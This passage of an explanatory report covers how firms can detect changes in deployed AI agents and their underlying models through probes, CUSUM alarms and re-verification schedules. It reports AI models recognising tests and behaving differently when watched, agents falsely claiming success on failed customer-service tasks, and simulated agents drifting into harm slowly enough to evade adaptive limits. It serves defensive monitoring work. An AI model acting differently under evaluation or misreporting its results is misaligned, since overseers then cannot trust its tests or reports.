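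Running the test more often does not help either, because it reduces ε but not b. The firm gets a more precise estimate of how the agent behaves in tests. Repetition may even increase b. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists memory of well-known benchmarks among the ways models recognise a test, and a test that stays in use for years has more time to end up in training data.

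Test recognition affects every scheduled check, however often the firm runs it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which presents a method for detecting changes in how models tend to behave, calls it "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument". The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an opinion on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

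The threat to measuring the invoice agent's ordinary accuracy is probably small, because a past invoice looks like any other and the agent has little reason to read it differently. The threat is greater for the firm's rule that the agent must never try to change a supplier's bank details. A made-up request to change them can look like a trap, so an agent that refuses it in every test might still act on a real one.

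The most promising remedy is to build tests from real work. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, from OpenAI, describes a method that uses recent conversations with users to predict how often a new model will misbehave. Models suspected they were being tested about as often in these simulations as in real use, and much more often in traditional tests. In 8 of the 11 cases where the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation was more accurate than assuming the previous rate would continue.

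Outside evaluators can rarely do this because, as OpenAI acknowledges, real conversations are private and companies usually cannot share them. The accounting firm can do it more easily because it already has the invoices. Each week it could take a few dozen recent invoices whose entries the clerk has confirmed, put copies into the agent's normal queue, and delete the agent's drafts before they reach the ledger. To test the rule about bank details, it could copy a real supplier's letter and change only the account number.

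## Cheap tests for a change in the underlying model

A full check of the invoice agent takes 1,200 attempts, so the firm will probably run one no more than once every few weeks. A change detector is a much smaller test that the firm can run every hour. It compares the model's current outputs with a stored reference and signals when they differ, but it doesn't show what the model has gained or lost.

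A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so the firm can't detect a change by checking whether today's answer matches yesterday's. Instead, it needs to compare two sets of outputs to test whether P = Q, where P is the probability distribution of answers when the firm collected its reference and Q is the distribution now.

A model chooses each token from a list of probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 1, the software uses the model's own probabilities, and near 0 it almost always picks the most likely token. Some providers also return log probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities, for the most likely tokens. A probability of 50% corresponds to a log probability of −0.69, and 1% corresponds to −4.61.

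Suppose the firm collects ten answers in March and ten in April and calculates some distance between the two sets. A permutation test checks whether that distance is larger than chance would produce. The firm pools the 20 answers, splits them at random into two new sets of ten, and calculates the distance between those. It repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If the model has not changed, it shouldn't matter which month an answer came from, and the real distance should be similar to the shuffled ones. If only 3 of the 1,000 shuffles give a distance at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.003, and the model has probably changed.

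### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole passages of text. They take 25 short fragments from Wikipedia in five languages and have each model continue every fragment ten times, for up to 50 tokens, at temperature 1. They then count the positions at which two continuations of the same fragment have the same token. The distance between the two sets is

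D = (average matches within the reference) + (average matches within the new set) − 2 × (average matches between the sets).

For example, two reference continuations might match at 6 of the 50 positions on average, two new ones at 7, and a reference and a new one at 5. D would be 6 + 7 − 2 × 5 = 3. If both sets came from the same distribution, the three averages would be about equal and D would be close to zero.

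Counting matching tokens is a compromise that detects many kinds of change from few samples. A test that counted only exact copies might find none in a small sample, and one that counted only whether each answer is correct would miss any change that left accuracy the same.

With false alarms limited to 5%, the test detected quantized or watermarked versions of five open models a median of 77.4% of the time. Watermarking adds a hidden statistical pattern to a model's text. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from full-precision ones. It nearly always detected a swap to a model from another family, but caught swaps between similar Llama models only about three-quarters of the time.

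Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on computer code and found that its continuations of Wikipedia text changed enough for the test to detect more than half the time. This is encouraging for cheap tests because it shows that a change made for one purpose can show up on unrelated prompts, so the firm may not need to guess what the provider will change.

In the summer of 2024, the team tested 31 endpoints, each a model served by a particular provider. All were supposed to run one of four Llama models, whose weights Meta publishes. The test flagged 11 of them and cost less than $1 per audit. Perplexity's version of the smallest model was about as far from Meta's weights as an entirely different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

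These 11 endpoints differed from the published weights, but they may not have changed over time. A firm that rents a closed model has no published weights to compare with, so it must use the provider's earlier answers as its reference. It should collect them on the day of the full check, because the capability profile describes the model as the provider served it that day.

### One letter and one token

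Whole passages are expensive to collect every hour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found that far less can be enough if the provider returns log probabilities. Their method works as follows:

1. Send the single letter "x" and request one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the leading tokens (5 to 20 of them, depending on the provider).
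2. Repeat this several times for the reference and again for the check.
3. Average each token's log probability within each set.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average those differences over all the tokens.
5. Use a permutation test to judge whether the result is larger than chance would produce.

If the averages for token i are aᵢ and bᵢ, and n tokens appear in the lists, the distance is

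S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|.

Suppose only two tokens appear. In March their log probabilities average −0.50 and −1.20, and in April −0.55 and −1.10. Then S = (0.05 + 0.10)/2 = 0.075. If a token is missing from the list in one reply, the method gives it the lowest log probability in that list, since its true value can't be higher.

The averaging is necessary because log probabilities fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed. Servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the arithmetic. Successive requests may also run on different chips. Checking for identical numbers would therefore raise constant false alarms.

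A one-letter prompt can reveal a change such as extra safety training because fine-tuning and quantization usually alter weights throughout a model, which slightly shifts the output probabilities for almost any prompt. Chauvin and colleagues tried prompts of up to 33 tokens and found them only about one percentage point better.

The main obstacle is access to log probabilities. When the team queried the endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to models from many providers, only 164 of the 710 that responded (23%) returned log probabilities.

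### Prompts where two tokens tie

For the remaining endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues developed a second method in 2026 that needs only the output. It uses Border Inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens tie as the most likely first token of the answer.

A model first gives each token a raw score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities. If only tokens A and B have any real chance, and A's score is higher by d, the probability of A at temperature T is

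P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)).

Suppose A and B are exactly tied, and a tiny change to the model then puts A ahead by 0.01.

| Temperature | P(A) before the change | P(A) after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50.2% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 52.5% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 73.1% |
| 0.001 | 50% | Almost 100% |

At temperature 1, a tester would need a huge number of samples to notice the change. At 0.001, a few are enough, because answers that varied before the change are all the same after it. If A had started ahead by 2, the same change would have been invisible at low temperatures, because the software would have picked A almost every time both before and after. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from a small change, relative to sampling noise, grows without limit for almost any change if there is a tie and vanishes if there is not.

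Exact ties are common in practice, though in theory they should be extremely rare. This is probably because computers round the scores and because the scores vary slightly between requests, so either of two nearly tied tokens can score highest.

To find Border Inputs, a tester sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that give more than one answer. A prompt with two equally likely answers gives the same answer all three times in a quarter of cases, so this method finds about three-quarters of such prompts. The tester then samples each of five Border Inputs 50 times to make a reference.

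Each later check sends the five prompts three times each and compares the answers with the reference. A prompt with an even tie returns three identical answers a quarter of the time, so that result on one prompt is weak evidence of a change. The chance of it happening on all five prompts, if each has an even tie, is (1/4)⁵, or about 1 in 1,000.

Chauvin and colleagues found at least one Border Input on 73% of the 131 low-priced endpoints they tested after trying 1,000 prompts. The figure rose to 78% with more prompts and extra spending on models that reason before they answer. The method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the team could not see the first token. That could be a serious limitation for firms whose agents run on reasoning models.

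A Border Input is also specific to its model. One found on an endpoint is almost no guide to endpoints that serve other models, so the tester may have to search again after a change, which costs only about half a cent per endpoint. Many endpoints also behave differently at temperature 0 than at temperatures just above it, so a tester should use exactly the same temperature for the reference and every check. Chauvin describes this difference as a mystery in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*.

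### Accuracy and cost on TinyChange

To compare detectors, the log-probability team built TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered versions of a model, from barely changed to badly damaged. Some were fine-tuned for 1 to 512 steps, some had a fraction of their weights removed, and some had random noise added to their weights. The team applied TinyChange to five open models with up to 8 billion parameters, producing 290 altered versions.

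The results are AUC scores, the same measure as the AUROC used for test recognition, where guessing scores 0.5. Here, the AUC is the chance that a detector measures a larger distance between an altered model and the original than between the original and itself.

| Method | Prompts | AUC | Cost of hourly checks, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | The letter "x" | 0.915 | $0.14 |
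| Small benchmark | 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 25 fragments of Wikipedia | 0.670 | $146 |

The difference in accuracy between the first two rows could be due to chance, since their 95% intervals overlap widely (0.864 to 0.958 and 0.802 to 0.944). Their costs differ by a factor of more than 2,000. Log-probability tracking reliably detected the loss of about one in a thousand of a model's weights, while the benchmark reliably detected a loss only when it reached about one in 16, and Model Equality Testing only when it reached half.

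In a later round of tests, Border Input tracking reached an AUC of about 0.9 at $2.20 a year without using log probabilities. A version of Model Equality Testing run at temperature 0 scored 0.61 at that price and reached 0.88 only at $67 a year. The later round used nine models and a wider range of alterations, so its 0.9 is not strictly comparable with the earlier 0.915.

All the costs are based on prices for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. The figures in the table are consistent with sending each prompt once an hour, so collecting the ten replies per prompt used in the benchmark's comparisons would take ten hours. The $2.20 pays for a complete Border Input check of 15 requests every hour. Collecting ten new log-probability replies every hour would cost about $1.40 a year, so the two methods are closer in price than they first appear, and either would cost the accounting firm almost nothing.

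All the methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the model. Chauvin and colleagues explain that LoRA moves the weights much less than ordinary fine-tuning does. After 16 steps on one model, it had moved them less than a thousandth as far. This suggests that the detectors respond mainly to how far the weights have moved, which is not the same as how much the change matters to a user.

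### How often endpoints change

Both of the cheaper methods have had a trial on commercial endpoints.

| | Log probabilities | Border Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoints | 189 | 53 |
| Checks | Hourly, over more than four months in 2025 | Daily, over 23 days in early 2026 |
| Total observation | 42.8 endpoint-years | About 3.3 endpoint-years |
| Suspected changes | 37 | 8 |
| Changes per endpoint-year | 0.86 | About 2.4 |

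An endpoint-year is one endpoint watched for one year, or several watched for shorter periods that add up to a year. At 0.86 changes per endpoint-year, a firm using one endpoint would see a change about every 14 months on average.

These numbers depend on the alarm rules. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, run every hour, would raise about 440 false alarms a year, so a monitor needs a much stricter rule than a one-off test. In the log-probability study, the team compared each run of 24 hourly replies with the 24 before it. They counted a change only if the distance S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average. An S of 1.0 means the leading tokens' probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average.

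This rule counts only large, sudden changes. In the laboratory, the same method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, so the field study probably left many smaller changes uncounted. The rule also compares each day only with the previous day, so it might never detect a change if a provider moved traffic to a new version gradually over several weeks. A firm should therefore also compare new replies with its original reference.

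For Border Inputs, the team measured the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If a prompt that used to give two answers equally often now gives only one of them, the distance is 0.5. The team counted a change if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four days. This rule excludes brief faults and any change in the first or last few days of the study.

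Nobody knows how many of the 45 alarms were correct, or how many changes the monitors missed, because there was no reliable record to check them against. The log-probability team asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI would not share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Two of the 37 changes affected both the free and the paid version of the same model, so the count includes some duplicates.

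One of the eight Border Input alarms matches a public record. On 29 January 2026, Together AI announced in its *Changelog* (2026) that it would now redirect requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a model about twice the size. Together AI's *Deprecations* page allows such redirects after three days' notice if the new model is an upgrade of the same line. The company described the two models' behaviour as compatible, while Chauvin calls the replacement "entirely different".

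A firm that kept the old name in its code would have received answers from the new model without any error message, though it could have learned of the change from the changelog. Four weeks later, Together AI withdrew the replacement as well.

Two more alarms concerned DeepSeek-V3-0324 on Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected requests for that model to a newer one on 23 January, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest that the other two providers may have made a similar swap. Their guess is reasonable, but Together AI's changelog is weak evidence of what other providers did.

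A third system has firmer confirmation. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, send a fixed set of prompts, totaling 800 short requests, every few hours. Their system adds up the evidence from successive checks and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. When they altered a model on their own server, the system detected four kinds of change at the next check but took 18 checks to detect a small change in temperature. In December 2025 it raised an alarm about the provider Parasail, whose staff confirmed that they had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

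The rate of endpoint changes in the Border Input study is not comparable with the rate in the log-probability study, although it was almost three times as high. The studies covered different endpoints at different times, and they used different rules to detect a change. One rule required a large jump in probabilities, while the other could respond to a tiny change if it lasted. Eight events are also so few that, even if they were independent, they would be consistent with any true rate from about 1 to 5 a year. They may not have been independent, since several providers could have replaced the same model in the same month.

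The rate of change also varied widely between providers. The log-probability study found nine changes in 4.1 endpoint-years at Fireworks and none in 6.9 at OpenAI, where the average rate would have produced about six. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, even though a user might expect a model with published weights to stay the same.

A yearly rate hardly makes sense for some endpoints. When Leshin and colleagues tested Kimi K2 in November 2025, nearly every check of DeepInfra's version raised an alarm, while the version served by Moonshot, the model's developer, was completely stable. An endpoint may seem to change constantly if the provider spreads requests over different kinds of hardware. A firm using such an endpoint would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

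### What an alarm leaves open

An alarm does not show whether the model has become better or worse. In one case on the provider Chutes, the output tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens. After such a change, the invoice agent would almost certainly work as well as before.

The size of the distance is only a rough guide to the difference in accuracy. Gao and colleagues found that it accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in accuracy differences on programming problems (R² = 0.39). Some pairs of endpoints were far apart even though both solved almost nothing, because one gave wrong programs and the other gave nonsense. After an alarm, it is sensible to run the full test before concluding that the agent has got worse.

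Passing a test does not prove that the model is unchanged, either. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers of AI models, used Model Equality Testing to check three of them. It warns that passing the test does not certify that a reseller is serving the right model, because the test covers only the prompts the tester tried. The two cheapest methods examine only the first token, so they would miss it if a provider made answers shorter at busy times without affecting that token.

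Partial changes are especially hard to catch. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) considers a provider that secretly sends a tenth of its requests to a 4-bit version of a small model instead of the 16-bit version. A tester would need about 72 requests to catch this using a prompt that allows many different answers, but could barely distinguish the swap from a false alarm using a prompt that nearly always gets the same answer.

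Halving the share of requests that a change affects doubles the number of requests a tester needs to detect it. Anthropic's routing bug in August 2025 at first affected about 0.8% of requests. If it had been as easy to spot as the 4-bit version, a tester would have needed about 900 requests, or more than five weeks of hourly probes. Within that time, the bug spread to a much larger share of requests.

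A provider could also cheat on these tests. A lone "x" with a request for one token looks nothing like ordinary work, so a provider could recognise it and keep sending it to the old model, or return log probabilities stored from that model. Chauvin and colleagues think being caught cheating would risk more damage to a provider's reputation than an undisclosed update would. That is probably true of large providers, but it is less reassuring about an obscure reseller. The firm can make evasion harder by occasionally running Model Equality Testing on prompts that look like its real invoices, though this costs more.

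Providers can make these tests harder to run without meaning to deceive anyone. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when accessed through OpenRouter. At the same prices, requesting log probabilities once an hour would cost about $1.70 a year instead of $0.14, which is still cheap. It would be a bigger problem if a provider stopped returning log probabilities.

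Finally, these tests check only the model, because the firm sends the probes straight to the provider's API, bypassing its own instructions, the harness, the tools and the agent's memory. A detector on Anthropic's API would have found no change in the spring of 2026, when Claude Code's users were complaining, because the API was unaffected. It would also miss a bad habit that the invoice agent had learned from the notes it keeps about the clerk's corrections.

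## Monitoring an agent's behaviour at work

Probes of the provider's API miss changes to the agent's prompt, tools or memory. To notice those changes, the firm has to watch the agent do its real work. That work leaves several kinds of evidence, each of which can have more than one explanation.

| What the firm can count | A change it might reveal | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entries in a random sample that a second clerk checks | The agent has become less accurate | Harder invoices or a stricter clerk |
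| Corrections by the clerk who approves entries | The same | A hurried clerk who corrects less |
| Tool calls per invoice | The agent has stopped looking up purchase orders | More invoices that have no purchase order |
| Refusals and requests for help | A new model version is more cautious | More unusual invoices |
| Error messages and timeouts | A tool has changed | A network fault |
| Complaints from suppliers and clients | The agent is entering wrong amounts | One unhappy client |

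Only the first row measures accuracy fairly directly, and it takes a person's time. Software can log every invoice's tool calls, refusals and errors as they happen, but these are indirect signs of accuracy. If the agent used to look up the purchase order for 98% of invoices and now does so for 80%, something has changed, though its entries may still be right.

The totals can also stay the same while the agent changes. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps approving 73% of credit applications but for different reasons, which someone could learn to exploit. The paper proposes tracking the agent's written reasoning as well, but only as a proxy, because stable written reasoning does not prove that the agent's hidden reasoning is unchanged.

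### Building a baseline

An alarm needs a baseline, which is a record of the agent's normal behaviour. The best time to collect one is just after a verification event, when the firm knows how well the agent works. In the two weeks after 1 March, for example, the firm could log tool calls and errors on every invoice and have a second clerk check 1,000 standard ones. If 5% are wrong, the true failure rate is probably between 3.6% and 6.4%. Shukla (2025), in *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems*, recommends setting alarm levels during a "quiet period" of normal operation. This is sensible, although most of Shukla's evidence comes from simulated workflows.

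Many organisations find it difficult to monitor their AI systems. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops and a review of 87 papers that the US standards agency NIST conducted in 2025. Workshop participants were often unsure what to measure, how large a deviation should prompt action, and what to do after finding one. They lacked correct answers to compare outputs with, and the papers described such answers as often late, costly or unavailable. Logs were scattered across systems, and people who reviewed outputs by hand struggled to keep up as companies gave AI to more users. One participant warned that automated requests for feedback draw responses mostly from unhappy users.

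The workshops also left open how often to monitor and when to re-evaluate. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The report collects opinions and does not test methods, so it shows what practitioners find hard but not which remedies work.

### How a CUSUM alarm works

Suppose the firm monitors standard invoices from its larger clients, about 200 each working day. It expects 5% of the entries to be wrong and wants an alarm if the rate reaches 10%. It could set a daily limit on errors, but a day with only a few checked invoices would reveal very little. A CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, carries the evidence forward from one checked invoice to the next:

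Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ).

Here S is the running total, which starts at zero, and x is the evidence from the latest invoice. This evidence is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the result would be at a 10% failure rate than at 5%. A failure would be twice as likely, so it adds ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.693. A success would be slightly less likely, so it subtracts 0.054, because ln(0.90/0.95) = −0.054.

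About 13 successes therefore cancel one failure. At a 5% failure rate there are 19 successes for every failure, so the total keeps falling back to zero. At 10% there are only nine, so every ten invoices add an average of 0.207 to the total (0.693 − 9 × 0.054).

The reset at zero prevents months of good work from hiding a later decline. Without it, 10,000 invoices at a 5% failure rate would bring the total down to about −167. If the rate then rose to 10%, the total would take about 8,500 more invoices to reach the alarm threshold.

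The firm sets that threshold at 9.2, the natural logarithm of 10,000. When the total reaches 9.2, the results since the last reset are 10,000 times as likely at a 10% failure rate as at 5%. This threshold guarantees an average of at least 10,000 checked invoices between false alarms. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) extends an approximate version of this guarantee to text monitors that estimate normal behaviour from only a small sample.

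If the error rate really rises to 10%, the total climbs by about 0.0207 per checked invoice, so the alarm goes off after roughly 450 checks (9.2/0.0207). That takes just over two working days if the firm checks every invoice. If it checks a random 5%, it gets ten results a day, and the alarm takes about 45 working days. By then the agent will have made about 900 wrong entries, twice as many as it would have made at the old rate.

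Late results add to the delay. A firm that learns whether an entry was right only when the client closes its books at the end of the month could wait several weeks for the alarm, even if it checks every entry.

### False alarms and slow alarms

Lowering the threshold detects changes sooner but causes more false alarms. The guarantee of 10,000 invoices is very cautious here, because by a standard approximation the true average between false alarms at a threshold of 9.2 is about 600,000 invoices. A threshold of about 5 would reduce that average to roughly 10,000 and detect the rise to 10% after about 250 checked invoices.

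This matters most to a firm that checks few invoices. Checking 10,000 invoices at ten a day takes 1,000 working days, or about four years, so the lower threshold would still rarely cause a false alarm. It would also cut the wait for a real alarm from nine weeks to five.

The alarm is also tuned to a specific size of change. If failures rose from 5% to only 7%, successes would still slightly outweigh them in the total. The alarm would then go off only after a chance run of failures, which would probably take several thousand invoices. The firm could run a second CUSUM tuned to a smaller rise, but small changes take more evidence to detect with any method.

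Monitoring many things at once multiplies false alarms. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) tested five common drift detectors on census data for 30 simulated days in which nothing changed. One of them, the Population Stability Index, sorts values into bins and compares the share in each bin with a reference. It raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, but on fewer than two days on average with batches of 200.

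The false alarms are mostly due to small samples. With 50 records in ten bins, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.18, close to the usual alarm limit of 0.2, and any of the 14 columns in Singh's data could exceed that limit. Another detector almost never raised a false alarm, but it almost never detected real drift either. These tests did not involve agents, but frequent false alarms could also occur if the accounting firm compared tool calls every day for each small client, and staff who got one every morning would soon stop reading them.

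### Trials on real systems

The trial closest to the accounting firm's problem was at the University of California, San Francisco, where an AI scribe drafts clinical notes and doctors edit them. Zhou and colleagues used drafts and edits from the 60 days before and after a known update to the scribe's model. They compared monitors that tested for a kind of change chosen in advance with adaptive monitors, which detected apparent changes in incoming notes and tested whether they continued in later ones. With a baseline of only 30 notes, the adaptive monitors detected the update much faster at the same nominal false-alarm level.

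One of the adaptive monitors could also describe the change in words. The drafts had become more concise, and doctors had to reorganise them or remove irrelevant material less often. Many rheumatologists said the notes had improved, so the alarm was probably about upward drift. The trial covered one update in one department, but it suggests that what people correct can be as informative as how often they correct it.

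In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) looked for signs of failure on a shorter timescale, within a single task. The main monitor learned from healthy runs what each step normally looks like, then used CUSUM alarms, which add up departures from normal. When Dubey planted faults in live agents' work, the monitor caught 48% to 100% of cases where the agent repeated itself in a loop, depending on the data set, but at most 20% of cases where it received the wrong document.

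The baseline did not transfer between models. Dubey set up the monitor on one small open model and used it on another, with the same tasks and tools. The monitor flagged 75% of healthy runs and distinguished good runs from bad ones no better than chance. A new baseline from the second model fixed most of the problem. A firm that changes its agent's model should expect to rebuild its baseline, even if the work stays the same.

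In one comparison, an arithmetic check did better than the statistical monitor. The check recalculated each answer's total from the figures the agent had received from its tools. It caught 60% of failures and flagged none of the 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% of failures and flagged 17% of the healthy runs. The accounting firm could similarly check that each drafted amount matches the invoice lines and the purchase order.

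Such a check could also solve much of the labelling problem. Suppose it catches 60% of the invoice agent's errors, both before and after a change, and never flags a correct entry. The failures it finds would rise from 3% to 6% of invoices. A CUSUM tuned to that rise would need about 760 invoices to raise an alarm, but because the program checks every invoice, that would take about four working days instead of 45. However, the check would miss a change that produced only errors it cannot recognise.

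Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested whether a monitor could work without correct answers to check against. Three models kept track of budgets, stock and similar records over conversations of 100 turns. Their accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. Over the conversation, GPT-4o-mini's repeated answers to the same question became more alike, and its reasoning became only slightly less coherent. The model was reasoning consistently from a wrong version of the records, so a dashboard that tracked only consistency and coherence would have shown little sign of a problem.

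The decline began almost at once, so there was no stable period to use as a baseline. Single conversations also contained too little evidence. Şenol calculates that, if accuracy starts at 80%, the last 20 answers in one conversation are enough to reliably detect only a fall of about 24 points or more. With the last 20 answers from each of 18 conversations, a fall of about 5 points can be detected. The models were not the strongest available, but the statistical limit applies to any model. The accounting firm should therefore combine results from all its sessions.

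Companies also sell monitoring products, and a participant in the NIST workshops asked whether anyone had assessed them. Vendors' statistics about drift are only leads until someone finds the original measurement. For example, *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) repeats Rath's figure that a combination of remedies reduced drift by 81.5%, and notes that Rath's workflows were simulated. A reader who saw only the percentage in an advertisement would not know about the simulation.

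### Can monitoring replace re-verification?

A firm with good monitoring might stop running scheduled tests because it expects to notice any important change as it happens. That would be reasonable if live work used every ability that matters, the firm could tell how each task turned out, and the baseline stayed comparable.

The agent's live work is better evidence of how well it reads ordinary invoices than a test is. The agent handles 2,000 invoices a week, compared with 400 in the March test, and they are the invoices the firm cares about. Live work also avoids the problem that an agent could recognise a test and behave differently.

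Monitoring provides little evidence of how reliably an agent handles rare requests. Suppose a supplier asks the firm to change its bank details about twice a year, and the agent has handled both of this year's requests correctly. If an agent makes no mistakes in n similar, independent cases, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 78% for two cases. Şenol uses the same formula to show how little one can learn from a few quiet periods about a monitor's false-alarm rate.

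The firm would need 59 correct responses in a row to bring the limit down to 5%, which would take almost 30 years at two requests a year. It could write 59 varied test letters in a day or two. Waiting for real requests is also risky, because if another safeguard failed at the same time, the agent's first mistake could cost a client money.

Monitoring an agent's ordinary work provides no data on abilities that the work never requires. An agent could process a million invoices correctly without giving any evidence about whether it can break into a computer network. If a new model or harness made it much better at this, its tool calls, corrections and error rates on invoices might all stay the same. The firm would learn of the ability only when someone used it, which might be too late to prevent harm.

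A provider with millions of users is in a better position, since almost any request will probably come from at least one of them. But monitoring only shows what users have tried, and a determined attacker with better tools might get the model to do more. A provider that has seen no successful attacks may not have had a capable attacker yet.

The firm could fill part of this gap by putting altered supplier letters into the agent's normal queue throughout the year. This would still be testing, with many small tests instead of one on a single date, and someone would still have to decide which abilities to test and write the cases.

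It can also be hard to tell whether a task succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed customer-service tasks from a benchmark. The agents claimed success in 45% of the failed airline tasks and 47% of the failed retail tasks, but in only 3% of the failed telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result. The tasks differed in other ways too, so the customer's checks may not explain the whole gap, but checking the records is clearly more reliable than accepting the agent's claim.

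Asking another model to judge the transcripts did not help much. Advani tried five judge models with several kinds of prompt, and none scored above 0.65 at separating false claims of success from real ones, where guessing would score 0.5. The judges tended to classify runs with confident closing messages as successes. A simple classifier based on word counts scored 0.83 on new tasks, but it needed labelled training examples.

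A clerk at the accounting firm checks the agent's entries, but the clerk's attention can also drift. Suppose the clerk comes to trust the agent and catches only 40% of errors by June, down from 80% in March. If the agent's failure rate doubles from 5% to 10% over the same period, the clerk corrects 4% of entries in both months, and the chart of corrections stays flat. The firm could estimate the clerk's catch rate by adding a few entries with known errors to the approval queue and removing them afterwards.

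The baseline becomes less comparable as the work changes. Separate totals for standard and difficult invoices would prevent a false alarm when the firm takes on harder work, as it did with the importers. But better sorting can't keep the baseline comparable for an agent that learns from its work, because its normal behaviour is supposed to change.

Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, tested alarm limits in simulations of small groups of agents that learned from one another. Limits fixed at the start repeatedly set off alarms during ordinary learning. Limits based on the previous 200 steps mostly avoided these false alarms, and they caught an agent that turned harmful over ten steps. When an agent turned harmful gradually over 800 steps, the limits shifted with it, and the system mostly stayed within them. Helm and colleagues suspect that every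 monitor faces this trade-off between allowing for learning and detecting gradual harm, though they have not proved it.

If the invoice agent's failure rate rose by half a percentage point a month, limits that moved with it might never raise an alarm, so the firm should also keep the March baseline. When the agent departs from that baseline, someone has to find out whether it has learned something useful or got worse. The clearest way is to test it on invoices whose correct entries the firm knows.

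If the agent passes, the firm can collect a new baseline. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that statistical guarantees may need to be suspended and rebuilt after a detected change. Monitoring therefore depends on verification to establish what counts as normal. Rao and colleagues also conclude that AI systems need repeated testing after deployment.

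Monitoring is still valuable because it covers the time between tests. A firm that checks every entry could detect a doubling of common errors within days, while its next full test might be weeks away. It might catch a temporary fault, such as Anthropic's routing bug in 2025, that begins and ends between two tests. Monitoring can also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. For example, if the firm's March sample had no American-format dates and one later causes a wrong due date on a client's invoice, the firm can add that case to every later test.

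## How often to re-verify: cost against staleness

Since monitoring can't replace full tests, the accounting firm has to decide how often to run them. Each test costs money, but the longer the firm waits between tests, the older the record it relies on. The re-verification interval, h, is the time from one verification event to the next. The best interval minimizes the combined cost of testing and staleness.

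How often to re-verify an agent depends on how its capabilities change. They may drift a little each week, or stay the same for months and then change suddenly.

### If the agent drifts gradually

For gradual drift, Zhang and Esposito derive an interval in *Reliability of AI Agents*. They treat the agent's true score as a random walk, which moves up or down by an unpredictable amount each week. The drift rate, q, is the variance of one week's movement. The variances of independent movements add up, so s weeks after a test the variance of the firm's error about the score is

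P₀ + qs,

where P₀ is the uncertainty left by the test itself.

The next step is to put uncertainty in terms of money. The firm uses its belief about the agent to decide how many entries to double-check and what to repair, so a wrong belief leads it to check or repair too much or too little. Zhang and Esposito assume that a mistake twice as large costs four times as much. The average loss is then proportional to the variance, and κ is the weekly loss per unit of variance.

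Between two tests, the drift term rises steadily from zero to qh, so its average is qh/2. If a test costs c, the average weekly cost is

c/h + κ(P₀ + qh/2).

A longer interval spreads the cost of a test over more weeks but lets more drift build up. If P₀ hardly depends on h, the total is lowest where c/h² = κq/2, which gives

h* = √(2c/(κq)).

At this interval, the firm spends as much on tests as it loses to drift.

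Suppose a test costs $4,000 and κ is $20,000 a week, with scores measured in standard deviations. An error of 0.1 then costs $200 a week, and an error of 0.2 costs $800. Zhang and Esposito estimate that the score of Zara, the job-interviewing agent, typically moved by 0.086 standard deviations a week. Using that drift rate, q = 0.086² = 0.0074, κq is about $148, and h* = √(8,000/148), or about 7.4 weeks.

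| Interval | Tests, per week | Drift, per week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | $4,000 | $74 | $4,074 |
| 4 weeks | $1,000 | $296 | $1,296 |
| 7.4 weeks | $541 | $547 | $1,088 |
| 13 weeks | $308 | $961 | $1,269 |
| 26 weeks | $154 | $1,923 | $2,077 |
| 52 weeks | $77 | $3,846 | $3,923 |

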